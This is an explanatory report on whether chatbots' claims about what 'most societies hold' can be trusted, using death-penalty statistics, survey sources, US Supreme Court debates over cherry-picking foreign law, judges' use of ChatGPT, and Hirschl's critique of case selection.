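# Can Language Models Be Trusted to Report What Most Societies Hold?

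## What it means to say that most societies hold something

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. If someone asks a chatbot whether most societies reject the death penalty, the reply will probably be a qualified yes, such as "Most countries have abolished capital punishment or no longer use it." This is a consensus claim, a statement that most societies, countries or people hold a certain moral view or have a certain legal rule.

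Claims about what most societies hold are much older than chatbots. Judges cite foreign law, philosophers appeal to what nearly all cultures condemn, and anthropologists have long argued over whether all societies condemn anything in common. A comparative lawyer's footnotes at least show which countries the lawyer looked at, but a chatbot often gives no list of societies to support its claim. Whether to believe the claim depends on what it means and how the model produced it, and neither is obvious from the wording.

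### Five choices behind the word "most"

The meaning of "most societies hold X" depends on what unit the speaker is counting, which of those units are included, what share is enough for "most", whether the speaker is counting laws, practices or opinions, and how broadly X is worded.

Countries are the easiest unit to count, since there are about 200 of them and their laws are written down. But they are a poor stand-in for cultures, because Nigeria and India each contain many peoples with different moral traditions, and some peoples live on both sides of a border. Researchers who compare models with surveys still mostly count countries, because the surveys report results by country. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, treated each country as a proxy for a culture and conceded that this does not fully represent the cultures within it. A third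 possible unit is the individual person, and using it changes the count most.

Which units get into the count is a separate matter. The United Nations has 193 members, but other lists of countries are longer, and surveys reach far fewer. Psychology has a name for the societies it has studied most: WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, summarize earlier work according to which WEIRD societies stress individual rights and autonomy, and other societies more often stress communal responsibilities and spiritual concerns. If that is right, someone who samples mainly WEIRD societies will find more agreement than exists, and will find it on the side of individual choice. (Whether neighbouring societies count as independent cases is a further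 problem, for a later section.)

"Most" can mean anything above half, though many readers will take it to mean something closer to "nearly all". A society can "hold" a view in its laws, in what its officials do, or in what the majority of its members think. These often differ. A parliament can abolish a penalty that most voters want to keep, and a government can keep a law that nobody has enforced for decades.

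Whether most societies hold a moral view depends partly on how the view is worded, because agreement usually grows as a moral statement becomes vaguer. Nearly everyone is against unjustified killing, but people disagree about which killings are unjustified. Agreement also varies by topic. In the survey data that Ramezani and Xu used, national averages differ widely on casual sex and much less on violence against other people. A claim about "traditional morality" that covers both topics would hide that difference.

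### Counting the death penalty

The death penalty is a good test case because the records are unusually complete. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) sorts 199 countries into four groups by their position on 31 December 2025. The list includes the UN's members as well as Taiwan, Kosovo, Palestine, Vatican City, Niue and the Cook Islands. The table below shows these groups alongside United Nations population estimates for mid-2023.

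| Position at the end of 2025 | Countries | Share of countries | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolished for all crimes | 113 | 57% | 1.72 billion | 21% |
| Abolished for ordinary crimes only | 9 | 5% | 0.34 billion | 4% |
| Kept in law, but "abolitionist in practice" | 23 | 12% | 0.61 billion | 7% |
| Retentionist | 54 | 27% | 5.41 billion | 67% |

"Ordinary crimes" are crimes such as murder. The nine countries in the second row keep the death penalty only for exceptional cases, such as offences under military law. A country is abolitionist in practice if it has not executed anyone for at least ten years and appears to have a policy against executions.

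The chatbot's yes is correct if we count countries. A majority have abolished the death penalty outright, and 145 of the 199, or 73 percent, have abolished it in law or in practice. But two thirds of the world's population live in the 54 countries that retain it, which include India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Japan, so the answer is no if we count people. Counting countries gives Vatican City, with about 500 residents, the same weight as India, with 1.44 billion.

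The count by people is fragile too, because India and China together hold more than half of the people who live under retentionist law. Excluding both countries lowers the retentionist share of the population from 67 percent to 49 percent. The majority therefore depends on two governments, which makes it weak evidence of what humanity in general has concluded.

Counting executions instead of laws changes the answer again. Amnesty International knows of executions in 17 countries in 2025. Those countries are home to about 2.5 billion people, or 30 percent of the world, so roughly seven people in ten live in a country with no known execution that year. India is the largest reason for the gap between this figure and the previous one. Its law keeps the death penalty and its courts imposed 128 new death sentences in 2025, but it is not among the 17 countries. Even in the group classed as "abolitionist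 in practice", courts in 11 of the 23 countries passed new death sentences that year, including at least 49 in Sri Lanka and at least 31 in Mauritania.

The threshold also matters here. Outright abolition, at 57 percent of countries, is a simple majority but less than two thirds. Abolition in law or practice is more than two thirds but just under three quarters, which is why Amnesty International writes "close to three quarters". Amnesty campaigns for abolition everywhere, and its headline figure is the one that combines law and practice. This is not improper, since anyone can recount the lists, but a chatbot that repeats the headline figure also repeats Amnesty's choice of what to count.

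One could also count what governments say they support. *India votes against UNGA resolution calling for global moratorium on death penalty* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026, 133 countries voted for a draft General Assembly resolution calling for a halt to executions, 33 voted against and 16 abstained. The 133 make up 69 percent of the UN's members and 80 percent of those that voted yes or no. They also outnumber the 122 countries that have abolished the death penalty in law, so some governments must have voted to pause a penalty that their own laws still allow. The Maldives, by contrast, is classed as abolitionist in practice but voted no.

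None of these figures measures opinion. Saying that two thirds of humanity live under laws that retain the death penalty is different from saying that two thirds approve of executions.

Societies agree much more widely on narrower claims. In 2025, Amnesty International recorded executions for drug offences in five countries (China, Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore) and executions for crimes allegedly committed before the age of 18 in two (Iran and Saudi Arabia). It is therefore safer to say that most societies do not execute children, which holds on almost any count, than to say that most societies reject the death penalty, which depends on how societies are counted.

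A count of countries can also go out of date. By Amnesty International's count, the number of countries that had abolished the death penalty for all crimes rose from 16 in 1977 to 113 at the end of 2025. But recorded executions rose by 78 percent in 2025, to 2,707, the highest figure since 1981, and Iran carried out about 80 percent of them. The total excludes China, where Amnesty International believes the state secretly executes thousands of people each year. In March 2026 Israel, one of the nine countries in the table's second row, adopted a new death penalty law for terrorism, which a model trained before then would not take into account.

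### How a model comes to produce the sentence

A person making the claim responsibly would do something like the exercise above, but a language model can produce the same sentence without doing any of it.

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is poor. If many writers have followed "most countries have" with "abolished the death penalty", the model learns to assign that continuation a high probability, though the writers may all have taken the claim from one another. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what people write and in which language. Around 7 percent of the training text of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, was in languages other than English, as Ramezani and Xu note. Developers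 have long since replaced GPT-3, and its proportions are a poor guide to current models, but current models still depend on what people happen to write.

Ramezani and Xu's method shows how directly a moral "view" can fall out of word probabilities. They gave GPT-3 a phrase such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of opposed endings, for example "right" and "wrong". The score for one pair of endings is

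score = log ( P(approving ending) / P(disapproving ending) )

and the final score is the average over five such pairs. If the model gives "right" a probability of 2 percent and "wrong" a probability of 1 percent, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69, and the positive sign counts as approval. Nowhere in this procedure does the model consult a tally of what people in the country think. The risk is that the score follows what English-language writers associate with a place. In the same experiments, GPT-3's scores for the death penalty, political violence and wife-beating in countries outside the rich West were more approving than the answers that people in those countries had given to interviewers.

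Developers then train the model further on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to score well on that prediction. Some developers also have an AI system do part of the judging, guided by written principles. This stage strongly affects a chatbot's manner, including how readily it takes a side on a moral question and how often it says only that "views differ across cultures". It can also correct factual errors that the judges catch. But a judge who reads "most societies condemn this" is unlikely to have data on societies to check it against, and may rate a confident, balanced-sounding sentence just as highly when it is false.

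Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. This helps a good deal on the death penalty, since a search can lead to Amnesty International's figures. The model still has to keep the qualifications, and it can easily shorten "close to three quarters of countries, in law or practice" to "three quarters of the world". For most moral questions no such figures exist, and a search will turn up essays whose writers claimed the same consensus on no better evidence.

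A current model with access to files and a calculator could count societies. It could fetch the country lists, match them to populations, report the totals for both countries and people, and explain why they disagree. But a reader cannot tell from the sentence "most societies hold this" whether the model counted.

### A model's own answer and its estimate of others

"Is divorce wrong?" and "Do people in Egypt think divorce is wrong?" are different questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model gives its own answer when a user asks a moral question without naming a population, and an estimate when the user asks how a named population would respond. "Own answer" means only that the question named no population, and does not imply that the model has convictions.

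A model's own answer to a moral question cannot be inaccurate in the way that its estimate of a society's views can. If most Nigerians reject euthanasia, a model that reports that they accept it is wrong about Nigeria, but a model that answers that euthanasia is acceptable is not. Much of the worry about Western bias in language models is based on their own answers, which do not by themselves show that the models misreport what others believe.

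Ramezani and Xu put both kinds of question to the same models. Without a country name in the prompt, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the moral ratings of a group of English speakers, about half of them from North America and Europe. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) With a country name, the correlation with survey answers from 55 countries was 0.41. Part of that drop comes from the questions, because the English speakers had rated matters on which most people agree, such as whether one should kill, while the international survey covers contested ones such as divorce. The comparison is now dated, but it shows that a model can closely match one public's moral views and still be a mediocre guide to everyone else's.

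The wording of a prompt can blur the distinction between reporting a society's judgment and making one. Mohammadi and colleagues used two templates, "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}" and "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}". Only the second is plainly about belief. If the country is Egypt and the topic is divorce, the first could equally be read as a verdict on divorces that take place in Egypt.

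A consensus claim is an estimate built from other estimates. To say that most societies condemn something, a model in effect has to estimate each society's view and then count the results, with all five choices settled. Users should also watch for shifts from one kind of answer to another during a conversation. Someone who asks whether the death penalty is wrong and hears that most societies have moved away from it has received a consensus claim instead of the model's own answer, perhaps without noticing.

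### What there is to check a claim against

For data on moral opinion, researchers most often use the World Values Survey, an academic project that has run in waves since the early 1980s. Its interviewers ask people to rate 19 kinds of conduct, among them divorce, euthanasia, tax cheating and political violence, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The seventh wave began in 2017. The version used by Ramezani and Xu, and also by Mohammadi and colleagues, covers 55 countries. It leaves out well over a hundred others, many of them small, poor or hard to work in. Even for the 55 countries, some data is missing, and Ramezani and Xu had 1,028 of the 1,045 national averages in a full set.

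Averages can also mislead. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same mean as one where everybody answers in the middle, although nobody in the divided country holds the average view. Missing answers can distort the mean too. Mohammadi and colleagues recoded "don't know" and refusals as 0 before averaging. Because the scale starts at 1, this makes a country with many such responses look stricter than it is.

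The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked a simpler question in its 2013 Global Attitudes Survey. Respondents in 39 countries said whether each of eight kinds of behaviour was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The share of people giving each answer is closer to what "most people think" ordinarily means than an average on a ten-point scale. However, the survey is more than a decade old, and opinion on subjects such as homosexuality has since changed a lot in some countries.

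The Gallup World Poll has the widest reach of the large opinion surveys. In a typical year, Gallup interviews about a thousand adults in each of roughly 140 countries, mostly about their lives, their health and their trust in institutions. Gallup asks little about right and wrong, and it doesn't survey places too dangerous for interviewers. The European Social Survey covers only Europe and a few neighbouring countries, but its researchers draw strict random samples every two years and ask in detail about personal values, immigration and the rights of gay men and lesbians.

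Psychologists' moral questionnaires reveal more about how people reason. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for instance, measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. But many of the largest data sets come from internet volunteers, who tend to be younger and better educated than other people in their countries, and they leave out people who are not online.

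Ethnographic records cover societies that no pollster has visited. Anthropologists have used the accounts of fieldworkers, missionaries and travellers to code the customs of hundreds of peoples, including many without a state or written law. These records are the nearest thing to a count by culture. But many of the accounts are at least a century old, outsiders wrote most of them, and they usually give one rule per people and say little about members who disagreed.

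Databases of constitutions and statutes, and single-issue lists such as Amnesty International's on the death penalty, record the written law on a given date, often for nearly every state. They mostly omit customary and religious rules that no legislature enacted, as well as differences within a country. Close to half of the 47 executions in the United States in 2025 took place in Florida, but Amnesty's list has one entry for the whole country. Compilers must also decide when two differently worded statutes amount to the same rule, and that decision can determine how many states are counted as having it.

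## How courts have been accused of cherry-picking foreign law

When judges claim a consensus in foreign law, other judges often accuse them of cherry-picking, or citing only the countries that agree with them. The US Supreme Court has an unusually full record of these disputes because dissenting justices publish their objections alongside the majority's opinion. Readers can see both the claim and what a well-informed opponent thought it left out.

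### Two cases about opinion abroad

In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 decision that had let states punish sodomy. Chief Justice Warren Burger had written in *Bowers* that states had intervened against homosexual conduct "throughout the history of Western civilization". Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority in *Lawrence*, answered him with evidence from Europe. In 1957 a committee advised the British Parliament to repeal its laws against homosexual conduct, and Parliament largely did so ten years later. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man in Northern Ireland who feared prosecution under such laws. Kennedy noted that this ruling was authoritative in 21 countries at the time and in 45 by 2003, and he cited later rulings against Ireland and Cyprus. He concluded that "many other countries" had accepted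 the right at issue.

Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the majority in *Bowers* had never relied on the values of a wider civilization and had asked only whether the right had deep roots in American history. He added that Kennedy had ignored "the many countries that have retained criminal prohibitions on sodomy".

Kennedy's examples are enough to refute Burger, because a claim that Western civilization has always condemned a practice is false if a few Western countries have stopped condemning it. They cannot show that most countries accept the practice, since every foreign authority Kennedy named is European. He wrote "many" and not "most", but a hurried reader could miss the difference. Scalia also referred to many countries, but he did not name any of them.

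Two years later, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", rules out the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. As confirmation, Kennedy, again writing for the majority, made a much bolder claim than before, that the United States was the only country that still officially approved of the practice. Every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which prohibits it, and none had entered a reservation to that clause. Since 1990 only seven other countries had executed juvenile offenders: Iran, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and China. Each had since abolished the penalty for juveniles or publicly disavowed it. Kennedy gave separate weight to the United Kingdom, which had ended the practice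 in 1948 and whose Declaration of Rights of 1689 was the model for the Eighth Amendment.

The consensus claim in *Roper* is far better than the one in *Lawrence*. It covers the whole world and names the countries that had most recently executed juvenile offenders, and the state's lawyers did not contest the list. Scalia still attacked the claim, and some of his objections were good. He wrote that the majority had asked whether American states really applied the juvenile death penalty that their laws allowed, but took every foreign government at its word. Later events support him on this point. Kennedy listed Iran and Saudi Arabia among the countries that had given up the practice, yet Amnesty International still recorded alleged cases in both in 2025.

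Scalia also suspected that most countries that kept the death penalty but spared the young made it mandatory for certain crimes. Under a mandatory death penalty, a court can't spare a defendant for being young unless the law sets an age limit, whereas an American jury can always take youth into account. And the majority cited the UN convention's ban on executing juveniles but not its ban on sentencing them to life without parole, which Kennedy had offered as a severe alternative to execution.

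Two sides can each claim a majority from the same complete list if they count different parts of it. The majority's appendix in *Roper* sorts all 50 American states: 20 allowed the death penalty for juveniles, 18 had a death penalty but set the minimum age at 18, and 12 had no death penalty. Kennedy argued that a state with no death penalty has judged it wrong for everyone, including the young, so he counted 30 of the 50 states, or 60 percent, as rejecting the juvenile death penalty. Scalia counted only the 38 states with a death penalty, which he called "the relevant States", and only 18 of those, or 47 percent, rejected it for juveniles.

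### The charge of selective use

Scalia's most famous objection was that the Court used foreign law selectively. To cite it when it agrees with one's own thinking and ignore it otherwise, he wrote, "is not reasoned decisionmaking, but sophistry". If foreign opinion mattered, he argued, the justices would have to reconsider a good deal of American law. The United States was then one of only six countries that allowed abortion on demand until the fetus could survive outside the womb. The Netherlands, Germany and Australia let the state fund religious schools directly, which the Court treated as a constitutional danger. Other countries had rejected the American rule that courts must exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

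The last of these examples supports Scalia's argument more strongly than he showed. Zubaty's *Foreign Law and the U.S. Constitution* (2007) lists *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949) among earlier cases in which the Court looked abroad. In *Wolf*, the justices used international practice to find that excluding illegally obtained evidence was not a fundamental requirement of liberty. Twelve years later, the Court required states to exclude such evidence, even though no other country had that rule.

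Later in 2005, at his confirmation hearing to become Chief Justice, John Roberts said that looking for support in foreign law is "like looking out over a crowd and picking out your friends", which became the most quoted form of the charge. Senator Jon Kyl had complained that the majority in *Roper* spent perhaps a fifth of its legal analysis on the laws of Great Britain, Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Iran and others. Apart from Britain, Kennedy had named these countries because they had executed juveniles. In the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, Roberts gives two reasons for concern. The first is that a German judge is neither appointed by an American president nor confirmed by the Senate, and so should not shape law that binds Americans. The second is that foreign precedent, unlike domestic precedent, does not limit a judge's discretion, because a judge who finds no support in the decisions of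 France or Italy can look to those of Somalia, Japan or Indonesia.

The image of picking out friends in a crowd fits a judge who cites three or four countries, since with about 200 legal systems to choose from, a judge can find support for almost any position. It fits *Roper* less well, because that opinion described practice across the world and noted the exceptions. But this doesn't answer Scalia's complaint about abortion and religious schools, which was that the justices chose which questions to compare with foreign law.

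Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also dissented in the case, but, as *Justice O'Connor the Internationalist* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2005) recounts, she rejected Scalia's view that foreign law has no place in Eighth Amendment cases. She pointed out that the Court had consulted it in such cases for nearly half a century. She considered the Eighth Amendment special because its meaning depends on the maturing values of civilized society. If so, the Court can look abroad when it judges punishments without having to do the same for abortion or religious schools. Scalia answered that nothing in the amendment's text sets it apart, and that the Court had used the same reasoning about maturing values under other clauses, including in *Lawrence*. That is a fair criticism of the Court's practice, but O'Connor's rule would still meet his objection to cherry-picking if the justices kept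 to it.

### Foreign law as a source of reasons

Defenders of the practice say that critics have mistaken its purpose. They argue that judges would need a fair count of countries only if they were treating foreign law as votes rather than as a source of arguments. Zubaty separates four uses of foreign law. A judge can study old English law to learn what the Constitution's framers meant, look at another country's experience to predict what a rule will do, borrow a foreign court's reasoning, or use foreign law to establish that a universal moral norm exists and read the Constitution in that light. Zubaty thinks the first three can escape the objection that foreigners are making American law, but concedes that the fourth may not.

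Her example of the second use is *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), in which the Court upheld a ban on assisted suicide. The justices considered data from the Netherlands, then the only country with real experience of the practice. The data showed more than 1,000 cases of euthanasia without an explicit request, and 4,941 in which doctors had given lethal doses of morphine without such a request. Chief Justice William Rehnquist inferred that regulation might not protect vulnerable patients. It didn't matter how many countries agreed with the Dutch, because the Court was asking what had happened in the Netherlands. Even Mary Ann Glendon, a law professor generally sceptical of judges' use of foreign law, praised the opinion.

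A similar defense applies when judges borrow reasoning from foreign courts. A Canadian judge's good argument remains good even if no other court has ever accepted it, and an American judge who adopts it is no more bound by Canada than a judge in Ohio is bound by Vermont. *It Isn't True that England Is the Moon* (2017), an article in the *German Law Journal*, defends comparison with foreign law as a means of persuasion. It draws on the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, who holds that many criticisms fall away once judges use foreign law to help them deliberate and do not treat it as binding. On this view, the charge of cherry-picking is much weaker, because a reader can assess an argument without knowing which others the judge passed over, though it helps to have seen the best one on the other side.

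I would be less confident than Zubaty that this defence covers *Roper*.

She reads the case as an example of borrowed reasoning because Kennedy linked foreign opinion to the idea that young people's instability and emotional imbalance often play a part in their crimes. That reason would be just as good if only one country had acted on it. But Kennedy also wrote that the United States stood alone in the world, and that claim depends on a count of countries, which requires a fair sample.

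Kennedy wrote that foreign opinion was "not controlling" but gave "respected and significant confirmation" of a conclusion the justices had reached on other grounds. *The Supreme Court and foreign sources of law* (Calabresi, 2005) quotes O'Connor to similar effect, that Americans should not be surprised when their values turn out to match those of other countries. The Court had used foreign law this way before in *Coker v. Georgia* (1977), where a plurality noted that of 60 major nations surveyed in 1965, only 3 kept the death penalty for rape where the victim survived. Readers of that sentence can see how many countries were surveyed and when, but not who decided which nations were "major".

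Scalia's answer to this is probably his best argument. He wrote that if agreement abroad can confirm that an American consensus is reasonable, disagreement abroad must be able to show that one is unreasonable. A comparison that can only confirm the consensus is worthless as evidence for it. Defenders can rightly reply that a judge may take foreign disagreement seriously and still find the domestic arguments stronger, but the judge should then report the disagreement.

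### Would neutral criteria have changed the citations?

Several scholars have proposed rules for choosing foreign sources. Zubaty's *Beyond Cherry-Picking* (2011) offers criteria for constitutional cases, but maintains that foreign rulings never bind a domestic court. The criteria depend on how a court uses the foreign source. If the court uses it as evidence of a rule's effects, Zubaty considers whether the data are accurate and relevant. If the court borrows its reasoning, she considers how deeply the foreign court reasoned, the role of precedent, whether the foreign court was deciding a concrete dispute or reviewing a law in the abstract, and the wording of the provision before it.

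Kennedy's main citation in *Lawrence* would probably have met these criteria. The Northern Irish case was a concrete dispute about the same kind of law, and the court that decided it gave reasons and later followed its own decision. Countries that still punished sodomy would have qualified only if their courts had defended the ban in reasoned judgments. Kennedy would therefore have had a better justification for leaving them out, but his list would have looked much the same.

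*Roper* would have fared worse, because a treaty ratification or a statute usually comes with little reasoning, and a government's public disavowal of executions may come with none. Zubaty herself writes, in discussing the direct citation of statutes and constitutions, that the case is not entirely without fault. A deeper difficulty is that British law supports opposite results depending on how a judge uses it. Kennedy relied on it partly because the two countries' provisions have nearly the same wording. Scalia replied that if the Court used English law to recover the original meaning, the juvenile death penalty would easily survive, because the English clause had only barred punishments that judges had no legal power to impose. Criteria for selecting sources within each use do not tell the judge which use to choose.

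A simpler rule comes from the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, whom *It Isn't True that England Is the Moon* cites. He expects that as judges get used to foreign law, they will learn to explain why unfavourable examples do not apply, as they already do with domestic precedents, where now they often leave them out. This would have changed *Lawrence*, since Kennedy would have had to say something about the countries that kept their bans. It still would not stop a court from looking abroad only in cases where it expects to find support. For that, judges would have to commit themselves in advance, as O'Connor's rule for the Eighth Amendment would require. (Ran Hirschl has pressed scholars on how they select countries, a matter for the next section.)

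### Judges who asked a chatbot

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed that judges consider language models as a new source of evidence, alongside dictionaries, for what words ordinarily mean. He made the proposal in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a dispute over whether a landscaper's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom reported that he had asked chatbots whether such work counts as "landscaping". He acknowledged that a judge could try different models and prompts until one gave a convenient answer, but thought that judges could already do this with dictionaries. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers varied in wording but broadly agreed.

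In the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on opposite sides each asked their own question. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. The government had offered little evidence about the temperature inside the car and argued on appeal that the danger was common knowledge. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and reversed the conviction.

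Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and used ChatGPT to test his view of what was common knowledge. He asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car in those conditions, and the answer began with an unequivocal yes. His three law clerks asked the same question and also got a yes. He then gave ChatGPT the facts of an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). The answer was, in effect, that it depends. Deahl thought both answers matched common sense.

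The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about another earlier case, in which the court had held that common sense could not establish that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT gave a likely range of $3,000 to $5,000, so its confidence was a poor guide to what the law treats as proven. When Deahl asked instead whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that certainty depended on mileage, condition and other factors. This was roughly what the court had held. The National Law Review described these as dueling uses of ChatGPT.

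Neither judge's wording was dishonest, but each suited that judge's argument. Deahl's question about the dog also left out the shade, which the majority thought might have kept the car cooler, though Deahl believed the video showed hardly any. Having three clerks repeat the question could not reveal this problem, because they all used the same wording. To find out how much a model's answers depend on the question, one has to change the question, since repeating it shows only how much the answers vary by chance.

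Deahl also raised a more basic objection to his own method, that a correct answer from a model does not show that most people know it. ChatGPT could tell him that the forty-first element is niobium, which is hardly common knowledge. The majority shared his doubts. Judge John Howard, concurring, still considered both uses of the model good examples because neither judge had handed it the decision. He warned, however, that bias can enter an AI system at several points.

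These cases concern how Americans use words and what they can be expected to know. Neither Newsom nor the judges in *Ross* asked a model what most societies hold, and a model that answers their questions well could still answer that one badly.

### What carries over to chatbots

Roberts's first objection, that foreign judges are not accountable to Americans, has little bearing on an ordinary chatbot user, because a chatbot's answer binds nobody. His second objection, about cherry-picking, applies with some changes. A model has no case to win by leaving countries out, but it can still omit them because its training text contains little about them, even if no one intended the omission.

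The user, on the other hand, may well have a case to win. Rewording a question is easy, and it can change a model's answer, as later tests in this report show. Suppose a model answers one time in five that most countries forbid some practice. If the answers are independent, someone who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The user can then accurately quote it as the chatbot's answer.

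Readers of the quotation see only the answer the user kept. In *Ross*, Deahl could challenge the majority's question about the car because the majority had printed it, and in *Roper*, Scalia could object to Kennedy's use of particular countries because Kennedy had named them. A screenshot of a chatbot's reply usually doesn't show the four discarded answers or which countries "most" refers to.

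## Which societies are counted, and whether they are independent

Someone who wants to know what most countries hold usually begins with the countries whose law is easiest to read about. *The Continued Renaissance of Comparative Constitutional Law* (Hirschl, 2010) lists the "usual suspects" in constitutional law as Canada, South Africa, Germany and India. Three of the four allow same-sex marriage, so a researcher who looked it up in all four and reported the full result would make it look like the majority rule. Worldwide, only about one country in five allows it. Adding the United States, France and Spain would make the error worse, since all three allow it.

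The sample in this example is misleading, even though the researcher named every country and left out no inconvenient result. The features that make a country easy to study, such as a stable democracy and a court whose rulings foreigners discuss in English, are more common in countries that allow same-sex marriage. Statisticians call this selection bias, and a larger sample chosen in the same way does not reduce it.

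### Hirschl's complaint

The late Ran Hirschl, who taught political science and law at the University of Toronto, spent much of his career on this problem. He first set out the argument in a 2005 article and later expanded it into a book. In the article's abstract, which appears in Comparative Law Blog's *Hirschl on Case Selection in Comparative Constitutional Law* (2006), he complained that legal academics often overlook the basic rules by which social scientists choose cases, or have never heard of them. In *Comparative Matters*, his summary of the book for a symposium, he wrote that scholars in the field study almost exclusively "a dozen liberal democracies" and present their findings as general knowledge. He thought the choice also reflected a preference for the values that scholars associate with those countries.

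The constitutional lawyer Cheryl Saunders likewise observed that discussion in the field centres on North America, Europe and a few other states with similar arrangements. Bui and De Visser, in *Judicial Constitutional Engagement with International Law in Cambodia, Japan, and South Korea*, quote her as saying that, as a result, scholars overlook most of the world's countries, assume that they work like Western systems, or leave them to specialists with an interest in anthropology.

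The narrow sample biases results in a predictable direction. Hirschl noted that courts in most other leading democracies read rights more progressively than American courts do, so an American judge who cites them will nearly always reach a more progressive result. A judge who cited the same countries every time could not be accused of choosing only those that agreed, but the results would still be biased in this direction.

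Hirschl (2008), in *The Rise of Comparative Constitutional Law*, holds that whether a comparison needs a broad sample depends on its purpose. He excuses a lawyer who cites only the foreign rulings that help a client. He would encourage a judge facing a policy problem to look selectively at countries that have tried a solution, as the US Supreme Court did with Dutch data on euthanasia. But he says scholars who make causal claims must choose their cases by a method suited to those claims. Similarly, Dixon (2024) argues that each kind of comparison implies its own geographic scope.

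A claim that most countries hold something covers countries the speaker may never have looked at, so it requires a representative sample even though it isn't a claim about causes.

### Five ways to choose cases

Hirschl recommended five principles for choosing cases, which Abraham illustrates in *Ran Hirschl and the Possibility of a More Rigorous Comparative Constitutional Law*. One of them, the "most similar cases" principle, holds most things constant. Tom Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, which have similar cultural backgrounds and became democracies at about the same time. Their courts still gained independence to different degrees. Culture could hardly explain this difference, so Ginsburg looked to their politics. Three countries this similar would be a poor basis for claiming a consensus, because any agreement between them might come from what they share.

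The "most different cases" principle compares societies that have little in common apart from the features being studied. Chile and Türkiye differ in geography, culture and legal tradition, but both went through military rule and a return to democracy. If judges in both countries defer to the executive in similar ways, their shared history is a likely reason. Similarly, when societies with almost nothing else in common have the same rule, the rule is harder to dismiss as a regional habit.

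Researchers can also use one "prototypical" case to represent a whole family. Mitchel Lasser used the US Supreme Court for common-law systems, which build heavily on judges' past decisions; France's Cour de cassation for civil-law systems, which rest on comprehensive codes; and the European Court of Justice for law above the level of the state. This saves work, but it assumes that the other systems in each family resemble the one chosen. Brazil and Japan also have civil-law systems, and a study of the French court cannot show how their judges differ from French ones.

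Under the "most difficult cases" principle, researchers test a theory where it seems most likely to fail. Gerald Rosenberg argued that the US Supreme Court cannot bring about much social change, and tested this on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools that people most often cite as proof of the opposite. He concluded that activism by African Americans, not the ruling, had ended segregation. Anyone making a consensus claim can use the same method with little effort. To find out whether any country still executes people for crimes committed in childhood, a researcher can start with Iran, where such executions are more likely than in Iceland.

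The last principle is to study outliers, cases that existing theories cannot explain. Hirschl did this himself in *Towards Juristocracy*, which studies countries that gave courts new powers over rights without a change of regime. He argued that in Israel, a secular elite that was losing electoral support relied on the Supreme Court to protect its position. Studying outliers can improve a theory, but it does not show how common a rule is.

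None of the five principles can establish what most countries hold. The researcher picks the cases for a purpose, so the proportion of them that agree can't be used to estimate the proportion of all countries that do. Estimating that requires counting every country or drawing a random sample, ideally with a fixed share from each region. Hirschl's own list of comparative methods includes statistical studies of many countries, which can be done this way.

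### What his critics accept

Hirschl's critics mostly objected to his ambition to turn comparative constitutional law into a search for causes, and hardly anyone defended the narrow sample. Vicki Jackson, a Harvard law professor whose own book Hirschl had reviewed, agreed with him about the choice of cases and the reliance on the West. In *Comparative Constitutional Law, Legal Realism, and Empirical Legal Science*, she was kinder to scholars who know only a little foreign law. She pointed out that thirty years earlier most American scholars did not mention foreign law even in passing, and she did not want to discourage those who had started. Her argument is reasonable for a scholar who cites one German case for an interesting idea, but it does not support claims about what most societies hold.

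Jackson also doubted that social science alone would widen the sample. She skimmed the titles in twelve volumes of the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, which publishes the kind of quantitative work Hirschl wanted more of. The articles on foreign countries concentrated on the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Taiwan and Japan. Large databases of constitutions cover the whole world, but she warned that they favour formal law, because a written clause is much easier to classify than what officials actually do. Hirschl had given an example of what such databases can miss. Sweden and Norway have long had generous welfare states without much enthusiasm for rights enforced by courts, whereas India has strong constitutional support for social rights alongside vast inequality.

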